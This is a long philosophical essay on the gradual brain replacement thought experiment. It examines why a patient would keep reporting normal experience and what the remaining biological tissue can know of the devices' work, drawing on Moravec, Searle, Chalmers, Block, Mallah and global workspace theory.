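# Gradual Brain Replacement and the Reports of the Person Undergoing It

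## The brain replacement scenario and the terms it needs

Gradual brain replacement is a thought experiment in the philosophy of mind. Surgeons replace a person's brain a little at a time with devices that do the work of the tissue removed. Philosophers use it to ask whether experience needs a living brain or only something that works like one. Özkural (2018) calls it the brain prosthesis thought experiment in *What Is It Like to Be a Brain Simulation?*.

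In the version discussed here, the patient is awake, and a monitor beside the bed shows how much of the original brain has been replaced. At 10 per cent, the surgeon asks how things seem, and the patient says that everything feels normal. At 50 per cent, the patient gives the same answer and says that the lamp overhead is as bright as ever and the sheet is still cold. At 90 per cent, the patient again says that nothing has changed.

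The patient may be right that the lamp looks exactly as it did before the operation. Or the lamp may now look very dim, or there may no longer be anything it is like for the patient to see it, even though the patient still says the same words. A separate question arises if the devices have taken over vision while living tissue still handles speech. It is not obvious whether that tissue has access to what the devices are processing, or only to the signals that reach it.

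Four terms help in discussing both questions. The *remaining part* is the biological tissue still in place at a given stage. The *artificial part* consists of the devices that have replaced the removed tissue. *Boundary signals* pass between the remaining part and whatever stands in for the missing tissue. The *replaced fraction*, shown on the monitor, is the share of the original brain that the surgeon has removed.

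### Moravec's operation

The roboticist Hans Moravec described a very similar operation in *After Life* (1989), an essay adapted from his book *Mind Children* (1988). A robot surgeon numbs the patient's skull, opens it, and lays a hand full of microscopic instruments on the surface of the brain. The instruments map the chemistry of the top few millimetres and pick up the pulses passing among the neurons. The surgeon uses these measurements and a general understanding of neural architecture to write a program that models the uppermost layer of tissue. The program runs on a computer beside the table and receives copies of the real layer's inputs. The patient and surgeon compare the program's output with the layer's on a display that highlights any mismatch, and the surgeon adjusts the program until the two agree almost perfectly.

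Up to this point the brain is working as it always did. The surgeon hands the patient a pushbutton. While the patient holds it down, electrodes override the layer's own signals and send the program's output to the places the layer normally signals. The patient presses, lets go and presses again, and "should experience no difference". Once the patient is satisfied, the surgeon makes the connection permanent. The old layer still receives and reacts to its inputs, but its output no longer has any effect, and the surgeon cuts it away. The surgeon's hand sinks a fraction of a millimetre and the procedure repeats on the next layer, until the skull is empty and the computer does everything the brain did.

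Moravec's screen is the nearest thing in these writings to the monitor in the opening scene, but it displays errors in the simulation, not the fraction of the brain replaced. The story adds the running percentage. That percentage could be of neurons or of volume, and either will do here. The two could differ widely at the same point in the operation, since Moravec estimates that the brain takes up 100,000 times the space of the retina but contains only about 1,000 times the number of neurons.

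His 1978 essay *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* contains an earlier version of the story, in which the surgeon works on clumps of about 100 neurons. Fine wires carry each clump's inputs to the computer, and tiny relays sit between the edges of the clump and the rest of the brain. At first the relays pass the clump's signals through. When the patient presses the button, they pass the simulation's signals instead. Each step changes the source of the boundary signals reaching the remaining part of the brain, but not the signals themselves if the simulation is good enough.

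As part of the story, Moravec says that the patient never loses consciousness or even a train of thought. He gives no argument for this in the passage. In *Dualism Through Reductionism*, he grants that readers may take such proposals as thought experiments, but says he regards them as real and highly desirable possibilities, a way for people to keep up with machines that will otherwise overtake them.

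The physicist Roger Penrose, who reviewed *Mind Children* for The New York Review of Books in February 1990, found the passage horrific and thought the patient's confidence worthless. He argued that a volunteer might well fail to notice when the surgeon inactivates a small part of the cortex. As more of the brain went, less of the conscious self would be left to notice anything, and awareness would disappear. The worry is serious, but his argument fits a slightly different operation, in which parts of the brain fall silent. In Moravec's operation, the program keeps sending the neighbouring tissue the signals that the replaced layer would have sent. If the patient does lose something without noticing, the subtlety of the cortex does not fully explain why.

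The scenario also raises the question of whether the person who wakes up is the original patient. Moravec holds a view he calls pattern identity, on which a person is the pattern and process going on in a head and body, so preserving the process preserves the person. His opponents think the operation kills the patient and leaves an impostor. This dispute can be set aside here because the subject is experience and what people report about it, whether or not they are the original patient. A new person might have rich experiences, and Moravec's standard does not rule out that someone who counts as the original person has none.

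### Experience, access, report and introspection

*Experience* is what it is like for someone to see, hear or feel. The throb of a headache is an experience. Philosophers also call this phenomenal consciousness, and its felt qualities qualia. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), the philosopher John Searle doubts that anyone can define consciousness without circularity, and points to examples: it begins when a person wakes from dreamless sleep and stops under a general anaesthetic. He compares it to an on/off switch combined with a rheostat, or dimmer, because a system is either conscious or not, but a conscious system can be more or less so. Midway through the operation, then, the patient's experience might have weakened a good deal without stopping.

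Part of a system has *access* to information when it can use that information for reasoning, speech or action. A cook who smells burning and turns down the gas has access to the fact that the pan is too hot. Ordinarily it is enough to say that the cook has access, but during the operation one has to say which part of the patient has it, because the patient as a whole may be able to use information that the remaining part alone cannot.

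A *report* is anything a person communicates about their own experience, whether in words or by a gesture such as a nod or a squeeze of the hand. For example, someone may tell an optician that the second lens is sharper than the first. *Introspection* is the process by which a person forms a judgement about their own current experience, such as whether a toothache has eased since breakfast. They may keep that judgement to themselves or report something different, for example by telling the dentist that the tooth doesn't hurt after deciding that it does.

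Unlike the person in the dentist's chair, the patient in the scenario is assumed to be sincere. So if "everything feels normal" is false when 90 per cent of the brain has been replaced, either the patient's judgement about the experience is mistaken, or the judgement is correct but the words somehow fail to express it.

### Functional organization and functional isomorphs

The *functional organization* of a system is the pattern of cause and effect among its parts, inputs and outputs, whatever the parts are made of. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, the philosopher David Chalmers (1995) explains how to specify it exactly. One lists the components and the states each can be in, then states how each component's state depends on the earlier states of all the components and on the inputs, and how the outputs depend on those earlier states.

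A staircase light with one switch at the bottom and another at the top has three components, the two switches and the lamp, and each has two states. Flipping a switch is an input. The lamp is on when the switches are in opposite positions and off when they match, so flipping either one changes the light. The organization would be the same whether an electrician built it with copper wire or with radio switches.

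A *functional isomorph* of a system is another system with the same functional organization, in corresponding states, though it may be made of different material. Suppose the house next door has the radio version. If its bottom switch is up, its top switch is down and its lamp is lit, just as in the first house, the two staircases are functional isomorphs at that moment. Chalmers points out that without the requirement of corresponding states, his sleeping twin might count as sharing his organization, though the twin clearly does not share his experiences.

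A brain has functional organization at many levels. Chalmers notes that one could describe it as just two components, the left and right hemispheres, but that this description would be too coarse to be very useful. He asks for a level fine enough to determine everything the person is able and disposed to do, and thinks the level of single neurons is probably sufficient. In his version of the surgery, silicon chips replace neurons one at a time. Tiny transducers convert incoming electrical signals and chemical ions into digital form for the chip, then convert the result of its computation into the electrical and chemical output the neuron would have produced. Once chips have replaced two neighbouring neurons, they can exchange digital signals directly, so only the edge of the growing artificial part needs transducers.

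Matching the tissue at its boundary is a weaker condition than being its isomorph, and Moravec's operation sometimes meets only the weaker one. In the 1978 essay, the surgeon occasionally merges several simulated clumps into a single equivalent but more efficient program. Such a program could send the rest of the brain every correct signal without having parts that correspond one for one to the neurons it replaced. The merger would still matter to someone who thinks that experience depends on the fine pattern inside. Unless stated otherwise, the devices in the scenario preserve the organization at the level of neurons, both inside and at the boundary.

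The thought experiment is about what would follow if silicon devices could duplicate what neurons do, which is an assumption. Penrose, for one, believes that conscious thinking involves physical processes that no computer of the present kind could simulate. Chalmers replies to such doubts that if silicon cannot duplicate what neurons do, there are no silicon isomorphs, so the question of whether they have experience does not arise.

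### Functionalism and the biological view

*Functionalism* here means the view that the right functional organization is enough for experience. A functionalist therefore expects the patient to keep having experiences at 90 per cent replacement and beyond, because the devices preserve that organization.

The *biological view* is any view on which experience needs living neural tissue or some property that only such tissue has. Anyone who holds it expects the patient's experience to fade or stop at some stage of the operation, however well the devices work.

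Both labels cover a range of views. Chalmers defends a demanding form of functionalism, on which a functional isomorph has exactly the same kind of experience as the original. But his claim is also modest in one way, since he presents the link between organization and experience as a law of nature and leaves open whether experience is anything beyond the organization. Others would accept that the artificial system has experience but deny that it matches ours. Özkural thinks a simulated brain would probably experience something, but with a different "texture", because its physical states are so unlike those of a brain.

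Most readers will associate the biological view with Searle, but his position only partly fits it. He treats consciousness as an ordinary biological feature of the world and thinks it empirically absurd that silicon could duplicate all the causal powers of neurons. But in an exchange in The New York Review of Books, he denied that his argument shows that only systems made of neurons can be conscious. He holds that a conscious artifact would need causal powers equivalent to the brain's, and that running a program does not by itself supply them. So he accepts that an artificial part could in principle produce experience, but he does not expect the surgeon's chips to do so.

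### Who used the scenario, and for what

Searle calls the thought experiment "something of an old chestnut" and says he does not know who used it first. Moravec's 1978 essay predates all the philosophical discussions that Chalmers lists, the first of which is by the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn.

Pylyshyn (1980), in *The ‘causal power’ of machines*, was responding to Searle's argument that running a program could never be enough for a machine to understand anything. Pylyshyn asked what would happen if circuit chips with the same input-output function replaced more and more of the cells in someone's brain. If Searle was right, he wrote, the person would in all likelihood keep speaking just as before, "except that you would eventually stop meaning anything by it". He called this view astonishing and meant the example to count against Searle. As in the opening scene, the person keeps talking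 as before while something mental may be lost, but in Pylyshyn's version it is meaning rather than experience.

Steven Savitt's "Searle's Demon and the Brain Simulator Reply" (1982) and Tom Cuda's "Against Neural Chauvinism" (1985) continued the discussion, and Moravec's book brought the operation to a wider public in 1988. By 1992, when Searle gave the case a section of a chapter, he had been using it in lectures for years and in print since 1982. His patient is going blind. After trying everything else, the doctors plug silicon chips into the visual cortex, and sight returns. The brain keeps deteriorating and the doctors keep adding chips, until the patient can shake their head and hear the chips rattle. Searle then asks the reader to imagine the result from the patient's point of view. In one possibility he describes, experience shrinks away while behaviour stays the same.

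Chalmers took up that possibility three years later. He asked what it is like to be the patient halfway through the operation, in order to argue that experience could not fade without the patient noticing. Most earlier versions had focused on the finished replacement, where a functionalist and a defender of the biological view can each insist on their own answer and have little to say to each other.

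## Why the person keeps reporting normal experience

A chain of physical causes, running from the eyes and ears through the brain to the muscles of the lips, tongue and larynx, leads the patient to say that everything feels normal. If each device in the chain sends the same signals the missing tissue would have sent, the patient will say the same words. This explanation does not refer to experience, so a functionalist and a defender of the biological view can both accept it and still disagree about whether the patient sees or feels anything.

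### From the boundary signals to the words

Suppose the surgeon has replaced one neuron with a device that sends the signals the neuron would have sent. The neighbouring neurons are unchanged, and what each does next depends on its present state and the signals it receives, so they fire as they would have fired. The same is true of the neurons they signal in turn, all the way to the motor neurons that control the voice.

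With a large artificial part, signals cross the boundary in both directions, and it takes a little more care to show that no discrepancy creeps in. Let R be the state of the remaining part at a given moment, B the boundary signals arriving from the devices, and E everything arriving from the eyes, the ears and the rest of the body. Then

R at the next moment = F(R, B, E)

where F is the rule by which the living tissue responds. The surgery does not change F. At the moment of the switch, R and E are what they would have been anyway. B is too, provided the devices start in states that correspond to those of the tissue they replace. So R at the next moment is what it would have been. The signals that the remaining part sends back to the devices are then also unchanged, the devices respond as the tissue would have, and the next B comes out right. The same steps apply at every later moment.

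A sham operation helps show what "would have been" means here. In the sham, the surgeon leaves the brain alone while the monitor counts up to 90 per cent as usual. The patient in the real operation will say whatever the sham patient would have said, usually that everything feels normal. If the sham patient would complain of a stiff neck, or panic on seeing the number 90, the real patient will do so too. The patient's report can therefore change, but not because of the replacement itself.

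For this to work, B must include every influence the missing tissue had on the rest of the brain, through chemicals and electric fields as well as nerve impulses. The devices must also respond correctly to inputs that nobody tried while adjusting them, such as a question the surgeon thinks of on the spot. Finally, physical causes must determine what neurons do. Someone who believes that a non-physical mind influences the neurons, and would stop influencing them once the tissue was gone, will think that F leaves something out.

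### A brain with three modules

A toy brain with vision, judgement and speech modules in a row makes it easier to see which parts produce the words. The surgeon holds up a tomato and asks what the patient sees. The vision module receives light from the eye and sends a colour signal to the judgement module. The judgement module combines that signal with the surgeon's question and sends an instruction to the speech module, which moves the muscles.

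Suppose the surgeon replaces vision first. When light reaches the device, it sends the living judgement module exactly the signal for red that living vision would have sent. The module produces the judgement that the patient sees red and passes the instruction to the living speech module. Living tissue therefore produces the sentence "I see red" in response to a signal from a device. Whether that tissue has any information besides the signal is a separate question.

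Suppose the surgeon replaces the speech module first. The person's living vision and judgement work as before, and a device turns the resulting instruction into movements of the mouth. To replace the speech module, the device must produce whatever words the instruction specifies, including "I can't see anything." A device that produced "I see red" regardless of its input would give the wrong report when the surgeon held up a lime, so it would not be a replacement.

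The surgeon can replace the remaining tissue in either order, and the patient still says "I see red" at every stage. When devices have replaced the tissue for vision and judgement, they determine the content of the sentence and the living speech tissue utters it. Once the speech tissue is replaced too, the devices produce the sentence by themselves.

To say that nothing has *changed*, the patient also needs memory, which the toy brain lacks. Özkural expects a simulated brain to insist that its experience is the same as ever, because he thinks remembering means re-enacting an earlier state. The simulation would re-enact that state in its new medium, so it would have no memory of how things used to feel to compare with the present. He may be right, but the patient would give the same report even without this effect. If the surgeon replaced only vision and left the memory tissue alone, the remembered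 red would still match the signal for the present red, and the patient would still say that nothing had changed.

### Searle's three outcomes

In *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, Searle imagines three possible outcomes of the operation for the patient. In the best one, the patient's thoughts, experiences and memories continue as before, because the chips duplicate the mental phenomena as well as the behaviour.

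In another scenario, the patient's experience shrinks while their behaviour stays the same, and the patient knows it. The doctors hold up a red object and ask what the patient sees. The patient wants to cry out, "I can't see anything. I'm going totally blind", but hears their own voice say, outside their control, that they see a red object. In the end nothing is left of the patient's mental life, and the doctors notice no difference.

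In the remaining outcome, the patient's mental life is untouched, but they gradually become completely paralysed. The chips keep the heart and lungs going, and the patient hears the doctors conclude that the patient is brain dead and may as well be unplugged. Searle points out that cutting the motor nerves would have the same effect, and that people with Guillain-Barré syndrome can be completely paralysed and fully conscious.

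Özkural takes Searle to hold that experience would gradually vanish. But Searle's book presents this as one of three possibilities, and he claims only that nobody can rule it out by reasoning alone. He uses the three possibilities to argue that consciousness and behaviour are independent, so a system could have either without the other.

Paralysis is consistent with the argument from boundary signals, because it means that the devices have failed to pass the right signals to the muscles. Shrinking experience by itself is also consistent with the argument, which does not concern experience. The patient's amazement and wish to cry out are hard to reconcile with it.

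### Is there room for a new belief?

Chalmers replies that there is "simply no room in the system" for these new mental states. The remaining neurons fire exactly as they would in an intact brain, where they help support ordinary beliefs, such as that the object is red. None of their physical states is left over to be the belief "I'm going totally blind". The chips are no more likely to support that belief, since Searle is surely not suggesting that the patient's new beliefs depend on silicon. Chalmers grants that it might just seem plausible for a change of material to turn a few experiences from red to blue. But the patient goes from enjoying a basketball game to believing that they are stuck in a horror film, and he thinks a change that large would have to show up somewhere in the brain's workings.

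His premise is that beliefs depend on how a system functions, so they must show in some internal process even if they don't show in behaviour. Mogensen (2025) spells out a similar assumption in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, namely that noticing one's reports are wrong takes a certain kind of cognitive processing, and that the brain's fine-grained functional organization determines whether that processing occurs. If so, a patient whose organization has not changed cannot notice anything that the sham patient would not.

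Chalmers says that only a very strong dualist would reject the premise, someone who thinks beliefs can vary independently of anything the brain does. But Searle, who is not that kind of dualist, also has grounds to reject it. He writes that functional role and causal relations are irrelevant to the existence of conscious mental phenomena, which include conscious amazement.

Even so, rejecting the premise is not enough to support his story. Someone with his views could hold that a belief disappears as the tissue is replaced, much as Pylyshyn's talker stops meaning anything by the words. The story requires a new and opposite belief, in neurons whose every impulse is the same as before. The same firing would have to be the belief "that's red" when the neighbouring neurons are alive and the belief "I'm going blind" when chips have replaced them. Chalmers calls a rule of this sort arbitrary and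 capricious, and it is hard to see any reason to accept it.

Searle's better defence is that he describes a different operation. He supposes that the brain regions responsible for consciousness (he suggests the reticular formation, a network in the brainstem) are decaying while the chips duplicate the input-output functions of the central nervous system *as a whole*. The chips therefore have to preserve the nervous system's inputs and outputs, but not the signals inside it.

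In the toy brain, this could happen if vision decays without being replaced and the surgeon bypasses the speech module. The living judgement module receives no colour signal and produces the judgement "I can't see". But the surgeon has disconnected the speech module from the mouth and fitted a device that runs straight from the eyes and ears to the muscles, supplying the words an intact patient would have spoken. The patient now judges that they are blind and hears their own voice say "I see red". The brain can hold this new belief because the judgement module is in a different state from the one it would have been in with intact vision, and a surgeon who measured its activity could find the difference.

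The horror story is therefore possible if the devices match only the nervous system's overall inputs and outputs. In the scenario here they match it neuron by neuron, so anyone who accepts the premise about belief must reject the story. Experience might still fade while the patient calmly judges that all is well, a possibility Chalmers argues against separately.

### Can a device do everything a neuron does?

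All of this assumes that a device could replace a neuron. In *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, Cao (2022) argues that real neurons do much more than the simplest model describes, and that this limits which materials could replace them. In that model, a neuron adds up the impulses it receives and either fires or doesn't, which a chip could easily do.

A neuron's activity changes its internal state and so changes how it will respond later, so a full account of its output has to include those internal changes. A single dendrite, one of the branches on which a neuron receives signals, can also act on its own, producing a local impulse and releasing transmitter nearby with little or no effect on the cell body. A device with one output per neuron would not reproduce this. Astrocytes, which are glial cells rather than neurons, help regulate synapses, and in fruit flies they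 directly control some behaviour, including startle responses. ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy, also acts as a signal between them.

Godfrey-Smith (2016), in *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism*, gives the example of nitric oxide, a small molecule that diffuses through the brain. Neurons, glial cells and blood vessels all exchange it, and it affects how synapses change with use and how receptors are distributed. If a device sent its neighbours the right impulses but no nitric oxide, the person might still give the right answer at first, but the neighbouring cells might respond wrongly a week later.

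Taken alone, each of these facts mostly adds another function for the engineer to reproduce. Chalmers already gives his devices chemical inputs and outputs, and says that if glial cells play a part in the organization, the surgeon will replace them as well. A device could presumably release nitric oxide. Meeting all these requirements together is harder. A device that exchanges ATP with living cells in the right amounts must either make the molecule or draw it from the body, so it begins to acquire something like a metabolism. Cao thinks the brain's metabolic and informational processes are too intertwined for an engineer to copy one and leave out the other.

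Deep inside the artificial part, where no living cell touches the devices, a computer might calculate the effects of the chemistry instead of reproducing it. Cao objects that simulating a single interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond takes an enormous amount of computation, so a simulation that is possible in theory may be physically impossible in the time and space available. How much this matters depends on whether a simpler model could predict what the neurons will do without following every protein. But the devices do have to keep time, because a signal that arrives late can have the wrong effect. Chalmers accepts that one cannot expect the system to function normally if a replacement circuit runs much faster or slower than the original. He suggests running the experiment on a slowed-down or speeded-up version of the system, which is reasonable in a thought experiment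 but would not help a real patient.

Godfrey-Smith also objects, more generally, that as the surgeon replaces more neurons, the patient "must behave more and more differently", for instance in the timing of actions and in how much they vary from one occasion to the next. One reason is that a cell's machinery works at the scale of nanometres, in water, where water molecules strike each larger molecule trillions of times a second, and the cell gets things done by biasing this random motion. Another is that living tissue changes through use. A neuron given the same stimulus several times fires differently each time, which is part of what makes learning possible, whereas engineers design computer parts to change as little as they can.

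In *Can we make sense of subjective experience in metabolically situated cognitive processes?*, Rosenberg (2018) replies that Godfrey-Smith's attempt to ground experience in living activity fails, largely because metabolism is modular. If its modules can be separated, an engineer might be able to copy only those that affect signalling.

Small differences like those Godfrey-Smith describes would probably not affect what the patient says. "Everything feels normal" is the same report if it comes a few milliseconds late. A living brain never repeats itself exactly either, so the devices need only keep the remaining part of the brain within its ordinary range of variation. Cao is agnostic, or even optimistic, about reproducing very specific capacities under restricted conditions, and answering a surgeon's questions for an afternoon is closer to that than to living a whole life. But Godfrey-Smith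 disputes a stronger claim, that everything about the patient's cognition stays fixed while only the material changes. If that claim is false, the patient may keep saying the same words, but we would not have to believe that the experience behind them is the same.

Even then Chalmers's principle would survive, since it covers only functional isomorphs. Mogensen reads it as a conditional that could be true even if only living tissue can have the organization of a conscious brain. Cao agrees that her case is compatible with it. Chalmers adds that gradual replacement is surely possible between some systems, and that it would be arbitrary for the principle to hold only for those. That may be so, but a defender of the biological view can accept the principle and still deny that any chip will ever meet its condition.

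### When the replacement is imperfect

If the devices fall short by more than a living brain's ordinary variation, the boundary signals differ from what they would have been, and the report can change. If the artificial vision module in the toy brain sends too weak a signal, the living judgement module responds as it would to poor light, and the patient says that the lamp has gone dim. If it sends no signal, the patient says that they cannot see. With a faulty speech device, the patient may slur their words or fall silent while still judging correctly that the tomato is red, and a severe enough speech fault causes the paralysis in Searle's story. A fault in an artificial judgement module could even leave the patient insisting that they see perfectly well when the signals from vision have stopped, as some people with brain damage do.

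Strokes and tumours can have effects like these, and the surgeon would treat the patient as having an ordinary brain injury. In Moravec's version of the operation, the patient could let go of the button while the surgeon corrected the program. A complaint about the lamp at 40 per cent would be a reason to check the devices, but not evidence for the biological view, because living tissue sending the same weak signal would have led to the same complaint.

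## What the remaining biological part can know of the artificial part's work

Suppose the devices work well and one has taken over vision in the toy brain. The living judgement module gets a signal for red, and the patient says "I see red." "Access" has at least three senses here, and the living tissue may have access to the device's work in one sense but not in another.

### Receiving, holding and experiencing

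The remaining part *receives* signals from the artificial part when the signals arriving at the boundary depend on what the devices do. It *holds* a piece of content when its own states carry that content in a form it can use, as the cook holds the fact that the pan is too hot. It *experiences* the content when there is something it is like for that part to have it.

In the tomato example, the device measures the light in several bands of wavelength, corrects for the yellowish lamp and classifies the tomato as red. The judgement module receives a signal that depends on all of these steps, but it contains only the information that the tomato is red, not the measurements or the correction. If the surgeon swapped the lamp for a bluish one, the device would make different calculations and send the same signal. The tissue's use of the signal does not establish whether it also experiences red.

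In *On a confusion about a function of consciousness* (1995), the philosopher Ned Block distinguishes experience from access-consciousness. A state is access-conscious if its content is available as a premise in reasoning and for rationally controlling action and speech. "Holding" means roughly the same thing here.

His main example is blindsight. Damage to the primary visual cortex leaves some people with a blind area in their visual field. If an experimenter flashes a line there and asks what they saw, they answer "nothing". If the experimenter then makes them guess whether it was vertical or horizontal, some reliably guess right. Signals that depend on the line must reach whatever produces the guess. But the patient cannot reason from the line's direction until they hear their own guess, so the part of the brain that does the reasoning receives no usable content from the part that detected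 the line.

Block then imagines a patient who learns to prompt their own guesses, so that the fact that there is an X in the blind area pops into their thoughts. This patient could use the information freely but would insist that having it was nothing like seeing an X. Block knows of no such person and claims only that the case is conceivable. He also thinks people can experience something without being able to use the information. For example, you might be deep in conversation and realise at noon that a pneumatic drill has been going outside the window for some time. On his account, you were hearing it all along but could reason about it or mention it only from noon.

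Not everyone accepts that holding something and experiencing it can occur separately. In *In defense of a distinction*, Phillips (2026) responds to a proposal by Liad Mudrik and colleagues to call a state conscious only if it is both felt and accessible. He argues that Block may be wrong about the facts, but that changing the definition can't show this. The same caution applies to the operation. If living tissue uses a device's signal to produce a sentence, that is good evidence that the tissue holds something, but inferring that it experiences anything requires a theory of consciousness.

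### Mallah's partial brain

Jacques Mallah's unpublished paper *The partial brain thought experiment* (2009) describes a variation of the operation that makes the remaining tissue's position easier to see. The surgeon removes parts of the brain without replacing them, but the rest of the brain still receives exactly the signals that the missing parts would have sent.

1. The rest of the brain works just as it would have worked in an intact brain, because it is in the right state and gets the right signals.
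2. Once the surgeon has removed the last piece, there is no experience, because there is no brain.
3. It is not plausible that removing one small piece along the way ends all experience at once.
4. Experience must therefore shrink as the brain shrinks.
5. The rest of the brain cannot notice the loss, because noticing it would mean working differently.

The second step separates this case from ordinary replacement. A functionalist can say that all of the patient's experience remains after chips have replaced the whole brain, but if the skull is empty and nothing has taken over the brain's work, functionalists and defenders of the biological view have to agree that the experience is gone.

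Mallah thinks the experience becomes more and more *partial*, as some contents disappear and others stay. He allows that what is left might also become fuzzier, but says the brain would also lack the resources to detect that. Each belief stays unchanged until it disappears with the tissue behind it, so some beliefs become false. He says that if the visual system has gone but the centre for beliefs about experience remains, the partial brain will believe that it is having visual experience when it is not.

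His example is a person adding 23 and 45 in their head. The intact brain gets 68 and notes that it did not need to carry the one. The partial brain, which has lost the components that handle the units, computes "2_ plus 4_ equals 6_". It also notes that it did not need to carry the one, because it received that information through the signals at the boundary. It believes it has done a two-digit addition, but it knows nothing about 3 plus 5 making 8.

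### How much information crosses the boundary

Mallah puts no numbers on this, but the example is simple enough to supply some as an illustration. Suppose somebody picks the two units digits at random, each from 0 to 9. There are 100 equally likely pairs, so identifying the pair takes log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. The surgeon has removed the tissue that adds the units, and only the carry crosses the boundary. In 45 of the 100 pairs, the digits add up to ten or more. The carry is therefore 1 with probability 0.45 and 0 with probability 0.55, and on average it conveys

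−0.45 log₂ 0.45 − 0.55 log₂ 0.55 = 0.99 bits.

The remaining part can receive no more information than that about the digits. If the units digit of the sum also crosses the boundary, the remaining part can complete the answer, 68, and the figure rises to 4.03 bits. It then has the right answer but still not enough information to determine whether the digits were 3 and 5, 2 and 6, or 0 and 8.

| What crosses the boundary | Average information about the two digits | Pairs still possible when the digits are 3 and 5 |
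|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 bits | 100 |
| The carry | 0.99 bits | 55 |
| The carry and the units digit of the sum | 4.03 bits | 9 |
| Both digits | 6.64 bits | 1 |

These limits follow from a theorem of information theory, the data processing inequality. Let D be the digits, S the signals that cross the boundary and R the resulting state of the remaining part. If D can affect R only by way of S, then

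I(D; R) ≤ I(D; S)

where I is the number of bits that one quantity gives about the other. In other words, nothing the tissue does to a signal after receiving it can put back what the signal left out. Someone who learns only that two digits add up to ten or more can think about it all day without finding out whether they were 7 and 5 or 9 and 9.

The condition about D and S is easy to violate. If the surgeon reads the problem aloud and the patient's auditory tissue is still alive, the remaining part hears "twenty-three plus forty-five" and gets all 6.64 bits, regardless of what crosses the boundary from the region that does the adding. Mallah's example works only if whatever heard or remembered the units digits is gone too. Timing can also convey information. If the missing tissue would have taken longer with large digits, the delay is part of S and indicates something about their size. When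 the patient answers "sixty-eight" aloud, living auditory tissue receives the units digit of the sum even if it never crossed the boundary inside the head, much as a person with blindsight learns from their own guess.

The figures are upper limits on how much information the remaining part can receive, and therefore on how much it can hold. It may well hold less if a signal arrives in a form it cannot use. The figures don't support any conclusion about experience, so 0.99 bits is not a measure of how dimly anyone experiences the digits.

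The same limits applied before the operation. In the intact brain, the tissue that handled the tens received a carry from the tissue that handled the units, but it did not hold the 3 and the 5. More generally, correct boundary signals keep the remaining part in the state it would have been in without the surgery, so it holds the same information. The living tissue had no access to the inner workings of vision before the operation, so the operation does not take any away.

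Real brains seem to divide content in a similar way. In *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) showed 256 people pictures of faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, and tried to work out from brain activity what each person was seeing. In patients with electrodes inside the skull, activity towards the back of the brain distinguished faces from objects with more than 95 per cent accuracy, compared with about 70 per cent for activity in the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead. The team could also tell from activity towards the back whether a face pointed left, right or forwards, but mostly could not tell from prefrontal activity.

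The electrodes sample only some of the cells, so they may have missed something. But if the prefrontal cortex does lack information about which way the face is pointing, replacing the visual areas would make no difference to it. It would receive "face" from the devices but not "pointing left". The patient could still report the direction if the devices sent it to the speech areas by another path.

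### Why the order of removal matters

The information in the remaining part depends on which tissue the surgeon removes first. If the surgeon had removed the components for the tens instead, the living tissue would have computed that 3 plus 5 is 8 and sent off a carry of 0. It would have had all 6.64 bits about the units digits but no information that the answer was in the sixties.

In the toy brain, replacing the speech module first leaves the living tissue with both the colour and the judgement that the patient sees red. Replacing the vision module first leaves it with the judgement but without the measurements on which the judgement is based. If the surgeon replaces the judgement module first, the device separates two pieces of living tissue. The living vision module works out the colour, but no living tissue contains a judgement that the patient sees anything. The living speech module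 receives an instruction to say "I see red" but no information about how the tomato looks. If the modules are the same size, the monitor reads 33 per cent in all three cases.

It is hard to tell whether there is experience in the piece that contains the living visual tissue. In *Consciousness, accessibility, and the mesh between psychology and neuroscience* (2007), Block raises much the same problem for ordinary brains, asking how anyone could tell whether there is experience inside a module whose representations the rest of the mind cannot consult. A seemingly straightforward method is to find the neural basis of experience in people who are sure of what they are experiencing, then look for the same kind of neural activity inside the module. A surgeon could try this on the living visual tissue, but it would not help with a device, because a chip has no neural activity and the dispute is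 over whether that matters.

### The tissue or the whole hybrid?

The remaining part may not be the one whose knowledge matters. Block points out that access is relative to a system. Content becomes access-conscious through what the system as a whole can do with it, not through what happens inside a single module. The living tissue and the hybrid of tissue and devices are different systems, so each has its own access.

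When the surgeon holds up the tomato at 90 per cent replacement, the hybrid can name its colour, compare it with a tomato from yesterday and ask to eat it. The remaining living tissue may be a patch of cells that encodes little besides which muscles to move next. If "the patient" means whoever is answering the surgeon's questions, the patient is the hybrid. A defender of the biological view can agree and still say that only the living patch can experience anything. In that case, most of the system that says "I see red" experiences nothing.

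Another possibility is that the tissue and the whole are both conscious, and were from the start. Blackmon (2016), in *Hemispherectomies and Independently Conscious Brain Regions*, assumes that a thing's experience depends only on its intrinsic physical properties, not on what surrounds it. Patients remain conscious after surgeons disconnect one of their hemispheres. Blackmon argues that the other hemisphere must already have had its own mind before the surgery, alongside the mind of the whole brain. He extends the argument to smaller regions, which implies that a normal brain has many minds, some of them overlapping.

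If he is right, half a brain with the correct boundary signals has the same experience after the operation as before, because its intrinsic state is the same. Only the whole brain's mind could disappear, and the half could not notice because it never was that mind. Readers unwilling to accept so many minds can reject the assumption, but they then have to grant that what a piece of brain experiences depends partly on what it is connected to.

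#### Content that a device broadcasts

Global workspace theory is more definite about who is conscious of what. The psychologist Bernard Baars set it out in 1988, and neuroscientists including Stanislas Dehaene, Jean-Pierre Changeux and Lionel Naccache later developed a version for the brain. As Dehaene (2026) describes it in a lecture at the Collège de France, many specialised processors work in parallel on tasks such as processing faces or finding one's way. At any moment, a single coalition of them sends its output to a workspace of limited capacity, which broadcasts it to all the others. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) write that being conscious of information is "nothing more, nothing less" than having it enter this workspace, and that a machine could therefore do the same. The machine would need to make information available for flexible use throughout the system and to monitor itself.

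Suppose a device has taken over visual processing and the workspace is still living tissue. The signal for red enters the workspace and goes out to memory, speech and other systems. According to the theory, the patient is conscious of red even though a device worked out the colour. The patient is not conscious of the wavelength measurements because they do not enter the workspace, just as they did not before the surgery.

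Now suppose the workspace is the device and the specialised processors are alive. The device broadcasts "red" to all of them. On Dehaene and Naccache's account, the hybrid as a whole should still be conscious of red. No living processor has a workspace of its own, so the remaining biological part, considered alone, is conscious of nothing, even though every processor in it may be receiving the signal.

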